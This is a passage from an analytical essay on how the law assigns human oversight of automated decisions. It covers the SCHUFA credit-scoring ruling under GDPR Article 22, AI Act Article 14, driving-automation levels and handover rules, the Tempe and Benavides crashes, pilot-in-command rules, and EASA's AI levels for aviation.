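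The legal commentary site Verfassungsblog titled its article on the ruling *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). That is slightly too broad, because a score that lenders ignore isn't a decision under the Court's reasoning. If SCHUFA sent the same score to a bank that follows it without question and to another that barely looks at it, it would have made a decision only in the first case. SCHUFA therefore has to know what its customers do with the score in order to know its own legal duties. The Altius drone raised a similar difficulty under the US directive, since its classification depends on how people use it.

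Those duties can be hard to meet. Ruth Boardman, a privacy lawyer, explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that credit agencies, and not just lenders, must now comply with Article 22. An agency usually has no contract with the applicant, so it needs explicit consent or a law that authorises its scoring. Germany had a law on the use of scores, but the Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that the law was compatible with the GDPR, partly because it didn't cover the creation of scores. The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether the law was compatible.

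In February 2025, in a case involving the credit company Dun & Bradstreet's Austrian business, the CJEU added that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how an automated decision used their data. OQ had received much less than that from SCHUFA. A company that invokes trade secrets must still give the disputed information to the regulator or the court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

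The judgment applies beyond credit. On the day it came out, Hamburg's data protection commissioner pointed out that AI systems often prepare decisions much as credit agencies do, according to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*. Software that ranks job applicants is one example. If an employer interviews only the top ten, the software has arguably made a decision about the applicant in eleventh place, even though a manager chooses who gets the job.

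### When human involvement is real

Even after SCHUFA, a bank or employer needs to know whether its own final decision is solely automated. The Article 29 Working Party, a body of the EU's national data protection regulators, set out criteria in guidelines of February 2018, which its successor, the European Data Protection Board, has endorsed. Under these guidelines, human oversight must be meaningful and not a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If someone routinely applies the computer's results without influencing the outcome, the decision is still solely automated.

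An appeal court in Amsterdam took a similar approach in April 2023, in a case brought by Uber drivers whose accounts the company had closed for suspected fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases. The court in effect put the burden on Uber to prove that the review was much more than symbolic. It wasn't convinced, partly because Uber hadn't shown what qualifications and knowledge the reviewers had.

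These criteria are stricter than the AI Act's in one respect, because they cover what the reviewer does as well as what the reviewer is able to do. A bank employee who has the authority to refuse but never reads a file could have every ability listed in Article 14, and the bank would still be subject to Article 22.

In November 2025, the Commission proposed amending Article 22 to make clear that an organisation can rely on the contract exception even if a person could have taken the decision instead. The digital rights group EDRi saw this as weakening the safeguard, and reported in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that the change appeared to be gone from an early compromise among the member states. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the Council, which represents those states, agreed its position on the wider reform on 21 October 2026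 and then had to negotiate with the European Parliament. In the meantime, the original Article 22 still applies.

### A clerk who follows the score in 98 of 100 cases

Suppose a clerk at a bank handles 100 loan applications. A credit agency supplies a score for each applicant, and the bank's policy is to lend only to people above a certain score. The clerk can depart from the policy and does so twice.

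The clerk followed the score in 98 cases, but under the GDPR it matters which two were the exceptions, because the finding in SCHUFA was about low scores. If 20 applicants scored too low and the two exceptions were people with good scores whom the clerk refused for other reasons, then all 20 low scores led to refusal, which is very close to the facts of SCHUFA. If the clerk instead lent to two of the 20 low scorers, 90 per cent of them were refused, and a court would probably still conclude that the bank draws strongly on the score. But if only four applicants scored too low and the clerk lent to two of them, a low score led to refusal only half the time.

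The figure also doesn't show why the clerk agreed with the score. A good score and a good clerk should agree most of the time. Three clerks with the same record could have worked quite differently:

| How the clerk works | Is the bank's refusal solely automated? | Is the agency's score itself a decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks through without reading the files | Yes, under the regulators' criteria | Probably |
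| Reads each file, but departs from the score only if it contains an obvious error | Probably not | Probably |
| Reaches a view from the file before looking at the score | No | Probably not |

The second clerk is probably the most common kind in a well-run bank. This clerk does real work, and the bank can truthfully say that a person made the decision. But the applicant can argue that the agency decided, because its score nearly always settled the case unless it contained an obvious error.

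If the bank calculates the score itself, the argument from SCHUFA is weaker. The Court was worried about a gap that arises when one company calculates the score and another uses it, but here the bank holds both the file and the scoring formula. A court could still treat the bank's own score as a decision, since the Court's broad reading of "decision" doesn't depend on who calculates the score. But the bank would have a better case for considering the whole process, including the clerk's role.

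Under the AI Act, the scoring system is high-risk whether the clerk follows it in 98 cases or in 50, because it profiles people for a purpose listed in Annex III. If the bank runs the system, it is the deployer and must give the clerk training, authority and support. No particular rate of agreement breaches the Act, but a regulator might treat the first clerk's record as a sign that the oversight isn't effective, and would want to know how long the bank allowed for each file.

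If the bank only buys a score from the agency, the bank may not count as using the AI system. The agency may be both provider and deployer, and the legal duty to arrange oversight would then fall on a company that never meets the applicant. If the score comes from simple logistic regression, the agency may also argue that there is no AI system for anyone to oversee. Neither point would take the score outside the GDPR, which covers automated processing of personal data by any method.

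A refused applicant would also have a right under Article 86 of the AI Act to ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the right in Article 22, this one doesn't depend on the decision being solely automated, so it would help the customers of all three clerks. The AI Act's rules on credit scoring don't start until December 2027, so for now these customers have only the GDPR.

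### Whether Article 14 relies too much on the overseer

The main scholarly criticism of rules like Article 14 is that people are bad at the oversight these rules require. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies. Citing experiments on how people respond to automated advice, he argued that people generally can't perform the oversight expected of them. He also argued that the policies do harm by making flawed systems easier to adopt, because an agency can answer any objection by pointing to the employee who checks the results. That employee can then be blamed for the system's mistakes.

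Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier made a narrower criticism in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025). Article 14 requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, but a bank clerk could be aware of the bias and still approve the system's recommendations without checking them. They also objected that the Act puts this duty mainly on providers, although the bias depends heavily on conditions at the deployer, such as how busy the staff are, which a provider can't change by adding a warning to the screen.

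Defenders of the Act can reply that it doesn't rely on the overseer alone. High-risk systems must also meet requirements on data, accuracy and risk management, and Article 14 describes oversight as particularly important for risks that persist despite those requirements. The overseer is then a last check on a system that should already work fairly well. The word "effectively" also supports this defence, because a provider whose overseers consistently miss errors has arguably not complied, even if it has supplied the controls they need. Laux and Ruschemeier's own proposal fits this reading, since they want the technical standards under the Act to draw on research into automation bias.

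The reply works better against the charge that the Act depends on the overseer than against Green's point about evidence. Green would require public agencies to show that a form of oversight works before they adopt the system, and Article 14 doesn't clearly require this. Such evidence wouldn't be hard to obtain. To avoid affecting real customers, a bank could take a set of old applications, give 20 of them deliberately wrong scores, and count how many of the errors its clerks caught.

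## Who counts as the driver

Unlike a bank clerk deciding on one application at a time, a driver makes continuous small corrections, too many to list afterwards. Rules for automated cars therefore treat driving as a job and establish who has that job at each moment. Many lawmakers have borrowed from engineers' widely used standard for this, but they disagree about whether the person behind the wheel is still the driver while the car drives itself.

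### The driving task and the six levels

The standard is SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually called J3016. SAE, an engineering association, first issued it in 2014, and the April 2021 edition is current. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes a technically equivalent text, which iTeh Standards' *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* lists as due for revision.

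J3016 starts from the "dynamic driving task", which covers everything a driver has to do in real time in traffic: steering, accelerating and braking, watching the road, responding to what happens there, planning manoeuvres and signalling. Choosing the destination or the time of travel isn't part of it, so someone who tells a robotaxi to go to the airport is a passenger. Under the US weapons directive, by contrast, choosing the target matters more than steering the missile.

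The standard covers only systems that do some of this work on a sustained basis. Automatic emergency braking acts without anyone's approval, but only for a moment, so it doesn't count as driving automation.

The levels also depend on two other terms. A feature's operational design domain is the set of conditions it is designed for, such as motorways in dry weather. Fallback is the response when the system fails or the car leaves those conditions. Someone or something must then take over the driving or bring the car to a "minimal risk condition", meaning a stable stop.

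| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1: driver assistance | Driver does one, system the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2: partial | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3: conditional | System | System | User, when needed | Limited |
| 4: high | System | System | System | Limited |
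| 5: full | System | System | System | Unlimited |

The most important division is between levels 2 and 3. A level 2 system may steer and control the speed for an hour, but the driver must watch the road throughout and step in immediately when necessary. At level 3 the system also monitors the road. The person becomes a "fallback-ready user", who may look away but must respond to a request to take over or to an obvious failure such as a burst tyre. UN rules on level 2 systems, which EUR-Lex publishes for the EU, make the same division, and only systems at levels 3 to 5 may let the driver disengage from driving.

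### A level is a statement of intent

The manufacturer assigns a car's automation level according to the roles it has designed for the system and the user, and no set of tests can conclusively verify that level. In an example from J3016, a driver who stops watching the road while using cruise control still has the role of driver "even while s/he is neglecting it".

Two cars could therefore behave identically but have different levels. If the person in a level 3 car ignores a request to take over, the car may stop in its lane. J3016 calls this a "failure mitigation strategy" and attributes it to the vehicle, not the driving system. A level 4 car may also stop in its lane after a failure, but there the stop counts as the system achieving a minimal risk condition. A level 4 system must be able to achieve that condition whenever necessary, while a level 3 system may depend on a person. SAE International's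 *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) describes a clearer distinction between these two levels as the main change in the latest edition.

J3016 classifies a feature by its manufacturer's intent, which gives manufacturers some freedom. In 2020 Tesla told California regulators that its software for driving on city streets, part of a package it sold as "Full Self-Driving", was a level 2 feature. J3016 allowed this classification because Tesla intended a driver to supervise the software constantly. It also meant that the driver was responsible for the software's mistakes.

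J3016 advises against calling any of these systems "autonomous". In robotics, the word described systems that could make decisions independently and self-sufficiently, but people came to use it for anything automated. According to J3016, this usage hides whether a car relies on outside help, such as data from other vehicles, in which case "cooperative" would be more accurate. J3016 adds that autonomy in law means self-government, whereas even the most advanced car follows its algorithms and its users' commands. These are fair objections to loose usage, but they don't rule out the narrower sense of acting without human input, which a level 4 taxi plainly does.

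### A ten-second handover

UN Regulation 157 sets rules for a level 3 feature called an automated lane-keeping system, which drives on motorways and similar roads. The regulation took effect in 2021 with a speed limit of 60 km/h, which an amendment raised to 130 km/h in 2023.

Suppose a car is travelling at 130 km/h while the person in the driving seat watches a film on the dashboard screen. They must stay in the seat with the belt on, and the car must keep checking that they are available, for example by detecting blinks and head movements. Then heavy rain begins, which the system isn't designed for.

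- At 0 seconds, the system issues a "transition demand", using a visual signal together with a sound or vibration. The film stops.
- By 4 seconds, the demand must become more insistent and include a warning the person can feel.
- Until at least 10 seconds, the system normally keeps driving, though it may slow down.
- After that, if the person still hasn't responded, the system starts a minimum-risk manoeuvre. It turns on the hazard lights and slows down in its lane, aiming to brake no harder than 4 m/s².
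- At about 19 seconds, the car comes to a stop if it began braking at 10 seconds and braked at that limit. It won't move off again until someone drives it.

The car covers about 360 metres in the first ten seconds if it doesn't slow down, and about 160 more while braking. It ordinarily waits at least ten seconds before starting the manoeuvre, but after a severe failure it may start immediately. Takeover times in experiments also vary considerably, so some people may need more than ten seconds to understand the traffic around them.

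During a transition demand, when the system asks the person to take over, it can switch off once they take hold of the wheel, but only if it also confirms that they are attentive, for instance because they are looking at the road. Someone who holds the wheel while finishing a text message hasn't taken over unless they actively override the system.

For most of the handover it is easy to say who is driving. The system drives until it switches off, and then the person does. But if the person brakes at six seconds without yet holding the wheel, the car slows down while the system continues to steer. According to FAME's *DDT fallback-ready user* (2025), an entry in a European glossary based on J3016, a fallback-ready user who starts performing even part of the driving task becomes a driver. The system is still active under Regulation 157, so the person and the system share the driving for a few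 seconds.

Regulation 157 calls this person "the driver" throughout, even while they watch the film. That works for an engineering rule, but if the car hits someone at six seconds, a court needs to know what duties the person had.

### Assigning the role by law

The law can settle who counts as the driver by declaring who has which role. The 1968 UN road traffic convention requires every moving vehicle to have a driver. *Automated Driving Roles*, a glossary comparing national rules, explains that a later amendment treats this requirement as satisfied while an automated system drives in compliance with the rules, but doesn't declare the system to be the driver.

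US federal safety standards generally define the driver as the occupant sitting immediately behind the steering control, so a car without a steering wheel has no driver. In 2016 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, addressed this for one Google design by treating the car's software as the driver. Florida and Texas traffic laws both treat an automated system as the vehicle's operator while it is engaged, though Texas generally sends the ticket for a violation to the owner.

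Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* sets a "self-driving test", which a vehicle passes if its designers intend a feature to let it travel autonomously and the vehicle can do so "safely and legally". Unlike J3016, the Act requires the ability as well as the intended role. The government must be satisfied that the vehicle passes the test before authorising the feature.

The Act also uses the term "autonomously", which J3016 discourages, but defines it precisely. A vehicle travels autonomously if its equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. This excludes level 2, where the driver is supposed to do that monitoring.

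If an authorised feature needs someone on board, that person is the "user-in-charge". Under section 46 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the user-in-charge is in the vehicle and in a position to control it, but isn't controlling it. Section 47 gives them immunity from offences arising from the way the vehicle drives. They can't be guilty of speeding if the car speeds while driving itself, but they still have a driver's other duties, such as making sure the car is insured.

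The immunity has exceptions, and it ends when the time that a transition demand allows for taking over runs out. The person who brakes at six seconds without touching the wheel is harder to classify. They have begun to control the car's motion, so a prosecutor could argue that they stopped being the user-in-charge when they braked, even though the system is still steering.

An "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer, is responsible for how the car drives. If the car drives badly, this company can face civil penalties or lose its authorisation, but it doesn't become the driver or get points on a licence. An injured person can claim directly from the car's insurer. The Act has divided up the responsibilities a driver used to have, and for some purposes no one counts as the driver.

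Authorised features can also work with no user-in-charge, so the car can travel empty. *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*, a guide by the law firm SHMA, says that a licensed operator must then oversee the vehicle. The operator deals with problems during the journey, while the self-driving entity remains responsible for the driving. In August 2026 the full authorisation scheme had not started, so nobody could rely on the immunity.

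Germany treats level 3 differently. Under its Road Traffic Act, a person who activates the system and uses it to control the car is still the driver, even though they aren't steering. But they may turn their attention away from the traffic, as long as they remain alert enough to take over without delay when the system requests it or when it obviously can't continue. The German driver resembles an aircraft's pilot in command, who keeps that role with the autopilot on. In practice, both the German driver and the British user-in-charge may watch a film while the system drives, but only the user-in-charge has a general immunity.

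A 2021 German law created the role of "technical supervisor" (*Technische Aufsicht*) for vehicles that need no driver on board. The supervisor is a natural person who can deactivate the vehicle remotely and approve manoeuvres. They don't have to watch the vehicle continuously, but must respond when it reports a problem and contact the passengers if it has stopped in a minimal risk condition.

Suppose a broken-down lorry blocks the lane and the vehicle could get past only by crossing a solid line. The vehicle stops, proposes the manoeuvre and provides data about the situation, and the supervisor approves or rejects it. This works like Kiro's approval button, but the law specifies what the person is approving and requires the vehicle to supply information for the decision. If the supervisor orders a manoeuvre that would endanger someone, the vehicle must reject it and stay in or enter a safe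 state. In approving or rejecting a manoeuvre, the supervisor makes a tactical choice that J3016 would normally count as part of driving, yet German law doesn't treat them as the driver.

### The UN regulation of 2026

On 24 June 2026 a UN forum on vehicle standards adopted two parallel texts intended to provide common technical rules for every kind of automated car, which neither Regulation 157 nor the national laws do. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that automated systems will have to perform at least as well as a competent human driver, and that manufacturers will monitor them after they enter service.

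The main regulation, number 185, can enter into force no earlier than about 30 January 2027. In a formal notice dated 30 July, the United Nations told member countries that the regulation will be considered legally adopted and enter into force after six months unless more than one-fifth of them object. It was therefore not in force in early December 2026. UN News had expected the rules to take effect in roughly a month, which was wrong for this regulation. *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026), from CLEPA, the European car suppliers' association, was closer with its forecast of late 2026 or early 2027.

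The parallel text, Global Technical Regulation 26, falls under a different treaty, which the United States has joined. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that the forum's vote establishes such a text, but each country must then start its own process for writing it into national law. The text has therefore existed since June but does not directly bind any driver or manufacturer.

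Both texts define a driver as a human who performs part or all of the driving task, so the software can't be one. *The UN GTR for ADS*, a guide by the car-security company AUTOCRYPT, distinguishes features that need a "fallback user" to take control when requested from features that don't. In that guide, a fallback user has to be inside the vehicle, whereas J3016 allows a fallback user to take over remotely.

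Experts were already proposing changes that autumn. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists several from Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group. They point out that the text doesn't clearly define when a handover initiated by the system begins. They want it to specify that an early notice to get ready doesn't start the handover, because otherwise that notice could start the countdown to the person becoming responsible.

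They also propose that the system reduce its control gradually as the person takes over, but be able to increase it again if the car's response becomes unsafe. This seems sensible, since someone who has just looked up from a film may steer too sharply. It would also make it harder to name a single driver during the handover, because control could pass to the person and partly back again within a few seconds.

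### Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving system. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driving seat as the safety operator, whom Uber employed to watch the road and take over if necessary.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious accidents in the United States, found that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. But it kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and so failed to predict her path. It was not designed to account for people crossing the road away from a pedestrian crossing. It detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed it to wait a second before braking, to avoid reacting to false alarms. Uber had also disabled Volvo's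 own emergency braking while Uber's system was driving.

Vasquez was looking down for most of the last six seconds and looked up about one second before the crash. The NTSB concluded that she had been watching her phone, which was streaming a television programme. Her lawyers said she was only listening to the programme and had been checking work messages.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, Uber's weak supervision of its operators, Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's lack of oversight as contributing factors. Some months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew of its test cars from two people to one.

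Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family less than two weeks after the crash. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

J3016 isn't much help in deciding who was responsible. Uber intended to build a car that needed no driver, so the prototype was probably level 4 by design, but Vasquez had the duties of a level 2 driver. Those duties came from her job and the test arrangements, not from the level, which described the product Uber hoped to sell.

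The British Act would have produced a clearer answer. The car had no authorisation, and Uber had put Vasquez there to intervene immediately, so she would have had no immunity. The Act would have settled her role, but not whether one person could reasonably perform it for hours at a time, or whether Uber should also have faced charges for how it set up the job.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida. Unlike the Tempe prototype, it was an ordinary car, with a level 2 system called Autopilot. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured Dillon Angulo, who had both been standing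 beside the SUV.

McGee was clearly the driver under J3016, and he admitted that he hadn't been watching the road. He had also been pressing the accelerator, and Tesla argued that this had overridden the system's control of the speed. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had oversold Autopilot, let people use it on roads it wasn't designed for, and done too little to keep drivers attentive. McGee had settled with the plaintiffs separately, so Tesla was the only defendant at trial.

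In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible and McGee 67 per cent. Tesla's share of the compensation came to $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Dividing the blame allowed the jurors to accept that McGee was the driver, with a driver's duties, and still hold Tesla partly responsible for the way its product encouraged him to drive.

Tesla asked the trial judge, Beth Bloom, to throw out the verdict. She refused in a decision that became public on 20 February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supported" it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists Tesla's appeal to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, as pending. No later ruling had emerged by August, when the Chamber's page was last available.

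In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to reverse the judgment against Tesla, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Based on Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, that limit would be about $128 million, so Tesla would still owe around $170 million in total if the court granted only the limit.

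### Blame at level 2

The main complaint about level 2 is that people remain responsible for driving after the system has taken over most of it. Steering and adjusting the speed help keep a driver alert. Without these tasks, the driver has to watch a machine that usually gets things right, and may have only a second or two to act when it doesn't. The Law Commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland, which recommended the rules behind the British Act, were concerned about this passive monitoring and wanted a clear legal boundary between helping a driver and replacing one.

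Manufacturers reply that the driver has agreed to supervise, has received warnings, and can brake or steer at any moment. CBT News' *Tesla appeals $242.5M wrongful death verdict over Autopilot crash* reports Tesla's argument that driver error, not a design defect, caused the Key Largo crash. Another argument is that if juries make manufacturers pay whenever a driver misuses an assistance system, the companies may remove features that prevent other crashes. The Chamber of Commerce makes a related point in its brief to the appeals court, opposing any legal duty to adopt safety features that aren't standard in the industry.

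The reply is convincing about much of McGee's conduct. Driving at 62 mph while feeling around on the floor for a phone is dangerous in any car, and McGee was controlling the speed himself. A rule that excused him because Autopilot was on would encourage other drivers to do the same.

It is less convincing about the design. Tesla, not the driver, controlled where the software would switch on, how it detected inattention, and what the company's advertising led people to expect. The warnings matter, but a manufacturer that knows many drivers ignore them can't treat them as a complete solution. A shared verdict like the one in *Benavides* deals with this better than a rule that blames only the driver, though the right percentages are debatable and the court may still overturn the verdict.

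Shared blame also reduces the advantage of classifying a capable system as level 2. If the label shifted all responsibility to the driver, a manufacturer could keep automating more of the driving while leaving the customer liable. The British Act addresses part of this problem by making it an offence to market an unauthorised vehicle in ways likely to confuse people about whether it can drive itself. The new UN framework doesn't cover assisted systems, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, so it won't help directly.

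The separate UN rules for level 2 systems do require the car to monitor whether the driver is engaged. How well this works depends heavily on the method. In 2019, Autopilot judged attention mainly by sensing small turning forces on the steering wheel, which can show that a hand is on the wheel but not whether the driver is looking at the road.

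## Who counts as the pilot

Every flight has one pilot in command, who has the final say over the aircraft even when the autopilot is on. The rule comes from the "Rules of the Air" of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency. imibo's *Pilot in command (PIC)* reproduces the wording, which makes the pilot responsible for operating the aircraft lawfully "whether manipulating the controls or not" and the final authority over it while in command. The American version, in eCFR's *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, makes the pilot "directly responsible" for the operation of the aircraft and the "final authority" on it. Under both, the pilot may break the rules in an emergency if safety requires it.

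### Command without touching the controls

The engineering standard for automated cars identifies the driver by who performs the driving task. Aviation law instead requires that someone be designated pilot in command. AOPA, an American association of aircraft owners and pilots, quotes the US definition, which has three conditions: the person has final authority and responsibility for the flight, has been designated before or during it, and holds the appropriate certificate. None of these requires the person to handle the controls. A captain who lets the first officer land the plane, leaves the autopilot on for nine hours, or sleeps in a bunk on a long flight is still in command.

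The US airline rules (GPO, 2014) also separate authority from skill. The pilot in command has full authority over the other crew members and their duties, even without the certificates needed to do those duties. For example, a captain can overrule a flight engineer without being legally qualified to work as one.

The advantage of this rule is that there is never a handover to dispute. The captain remains responsible if an autopilot drifts off course, whereas in some automated cars the role of driver can pass between person and machine within seconds. The disadvantage is that the captain is responsible regardless of whether he or she could have known about the problem or done anything about it.

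Legal authority also differs from physical power over the aircraft. Captains of Airbus and Boeing airliners have the same final authority in law, but on most modern Airbus airliners, the flight computers normally stop the plane from banking more than 67 degrees, however hard the captain pushes the sidestick. Boeing has traditionally let pilots exceed such limits by using more force.

### Drones and the ability to intervene

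A drone may have a remote pilot, but regulators call it "autonomous" when no pilot can intervene in its flight. According to imibo's *Autonomous Operations Basics*, ICAO guidance defines an autonomous aircraft as an unmanned aircraft that "does not allow pilot intervention in the management of the flight". EU Regulation 2019/947 (EUR-Lex) defines an autonomous operation as one in which the aircraft "operates without the remote pilot being able to intervene".

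The EU defines autonomy as a property of a flight rather than of an aircraft, as ICAO does, so the same drone could make both autonomous and non-autonomous flights under the EU definition. Read literally, that definition would also make a flight autonomous whenever the radio failed. Official guidance on the regulation prevents this by excluding phases in which the pilot can't intervene because of a lost connection or an emergency procedure. It also distinguishes autonomous operations from automatic ones, in which the drone follows programmed instructions while the remote pilot can intervene at any time.

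Suppose a drone photographs a wheat field by flying up and down along fixed lines while the farmer stands at the edge with a controller but doesn't use it. The flight is automatic because the farmer could intervene. If the farmer had no way to intervene, the flight would be autonomous, even though the drone would fly the same lines and make no more choices. A drone that chooses where to search for a missing hiker isn't autonomous as long as a pilot can take over.

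| | The remote pilot can intervene | The remote pilot can't intervene, by design |
|---|---|---|
| The drone follows a fixed route | Automatic | Autonomous |
| The drone chooses where to go | Not autonomous | Autonomous |

The US weapons directive classifies the same cases by who selects the target. A loitering munition that hunts for tanks is autonomous under the directive whether or not its operator can recall it. Under the test for civilian drones, it would be autonomous only if the operator could not recall it. Definitions also vary within the drone industry. ASTM International, a standards body, defines "autonomous" as having the ability and authority to make decisions independently, which is closer to the weapons definition.

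The ability to intervene is a sensible test for civilian drones because the main danger is that the drone hits a person or another aircraft, and someone who can divert it may prevent that regardless of who chose the route. But the definition doesn't require the pilot to be paying attention. One person supervising twenty drones may be able to intervene in any one of them, but probably not in five at once.

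The definition of an autonomous operation is also partly circular. It mentions a remote pilot, but EU aviation law describes the remote pilot of an automatic flight as the person who monitors its course and remains able to change it. If nobody can change the course, it isn't clear that the flight has a remote pilot. It still has a drone operator. According to EASA's *What are the applicability dates under EU regulation 2019/947 and 2019/945?*, this is the person or organisation that owns or rents the drone, so a company can be the operator and its employee the remote pilot.

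### EASA's levels of AI

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has a more detailed scheme for AI in aircraft, control towers and other parts of aviation. It appears in a March 2024 concept paper on what EASA expects from systems that use machine learning. EASA starts from the four functions that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens distinguished (acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting) and adds authority, which it defines as the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval.

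| Level | What the system does | Authority left to the person | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A: augmentation | Supports gathering or analysing information | Full | Predicting how fast aircraft will climb and descend |
| 1B: assistance | Supports a decision | Full | Suggesting a radio frequency heard from air traffic control |
| 2A: cooperation | Acts automatically, under the person's direction | Full | Steering an aircraft from the gate to the runway |
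| 2B: collaboration | Makes some decisions and acts on them, under supervision | Partial | A virtual co-pilot |
| 3A: safeguarded automation | Decides and acts, with a person on call | Limited, after an alert | A fleet of drones with one supervisor |
| 3B: non-supervised automation | Decides and acts with nobody involved | None | A drone flight that nobody oversees |

"Full" authority at level 2A means that the person can check every decision and intervene in every action, without necessarily making every decision. At level 2B they can still intervene in every action, but the system makes some decisions fairly independently. The larger change comes at level 3A, where the person can override only selected decisions, and only when safety requires it and the system has raised an alert. Level 3B roughly matches the EU's definition of an autonomous drone operation.

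EASA's most detailed example of level 2B is a hypothetical virtual co-pilot called Proxima. The agency invented it because it knew of no compelling level 2 example outside research. In the scenario, a single pilot is flying an airliner from Paris to Frankfurt when the autopilot fails. The pilot flies by hand while Proxima handles navigation, talks to air traffic control and deals with failures. It also uses cameras and sensors to estimate whether the pilot is overloaded or incapacitated, and adjusts its help accordingly.

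The human is still the pilot in command, but EASA acknowledges that Proxima partly reduces the pilot's authority for certain tasks. However, at level 2 the human "consistently remains accountable" for the operation. EASA and ICAO can both be right, because EASA is referring to deciding without approval and ICAO to having the last word. Proxima's pilot has the last word because they can override anything it does, but a pilot hand-flying an airliner in descent may not have much attention left to check what Proxima has agreed with the controller.

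A system's level depends on its highest capability, and the developer should assume the higher level when in doubt. The level doesn't change during a flight, so the scheme is more stable than the US weapons directive, under which a drone's classification can change with how its operator uses it.

The concept paper doesn't follow its own rule consistently, though. One of its examples is Boeing's experimental taxiing system, which receives instructions from ground control, plans a route, and steers the aircraft once the crew has confirmed the route. The crew can override the system at any time, except when it reads the instructions back to ground control, which it does without waiting for the crew's approval. The paper acknowledges that this is a feature of level 2B, but argues for 2A because the system most closely resembles that level overall. Under the rule about the highest capability,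 it should be 2B. A wrong readback could matter, because controllers use readbacks to confirm that a crew has understood where to stop.

### One landing at three levels

Suppose an airliner is descending through cloud. At the decision height, often 200 feet, it either continues and lands or goes around, which means breaking off the approach and climbing away.

At level 1B, the system analyses camera images and recommends going around. The pilot makes the decision and flies the manoeuvre.

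At level 2A, the system decides to continue and lands the plane. The pilot has been monitoring the approach and can still go around. EASA uses a nearly identical case to mark where level 2A begins.

At level 3A, the system decides and acts, and nobody on board flies the aircraft. A supervisor on the ground oversees several aircraft and can override the system after an alert.

An airliner on approach descends at about 700 feet a minute, so it takes around 17 seconds to cover the last 200 feet. The pilot at level 2A can use nearly all of that time because they already know the situation. The supervisor at level 3A may hear nothing until the alert. If they need ten seconds to find the right aircraft on the screen and understand the problem, they have seven left, and the plane needs some of those to stop descending. For this decision, the level 3A system would probably work like a level 3B one,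 even though the supervisor has an override button.

### Rules still in draft

These levels aren't binding law. On 10 November 2025 EASA published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI. EASA presents it as a response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which include human oversight. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, described the agency in September as moving towards requirements for particular areas of aviation.

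The 2024 concept paper gave no guidance for level 3. A new draft, which EASA (2026) opened for comments until 12 August, covers operations in which the human is remote or absent. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog summary of the draft, one option is "delegated oversight", in which a separate system imitates a watchful human. If the final version keeps this option, it will be hard to reconcile with the AI Act, which requires oversight by natural persons. A second program may well catch errors that a tired supervisor would miss, which is a reason to add one but doesn't justify counting it as a person.

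In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) warned that putting a human "in the loop" isn't enough. It suggested asking whether the human's role is realistic in abnormal conditions and who remains responsible for a decision under advanced automation. The second question is pressing for air taxis. The World Economic Forum's *AI in aviation* (2026), an opinion piece by Eding Yi, argues that regulators must not only certify that a machine is capable but also define the authority under which it may act, for instance when choosing a new route in mid-air.

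Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, says humans must remain the sole decision-makers. Taken literally, that would rule out everything from level 2B up and any level 2A system that makes decisions itself, such as the one that decides to continue the landing. Pilots have an obvious interest in this position, but they also know better than most people what it is like to supervise a cockpit. The best way to test the position is to look at older systems that already override pilots or act without their approval. None of the three below depends on machine learning, so they wouldn't have a level in EASA's scheme.

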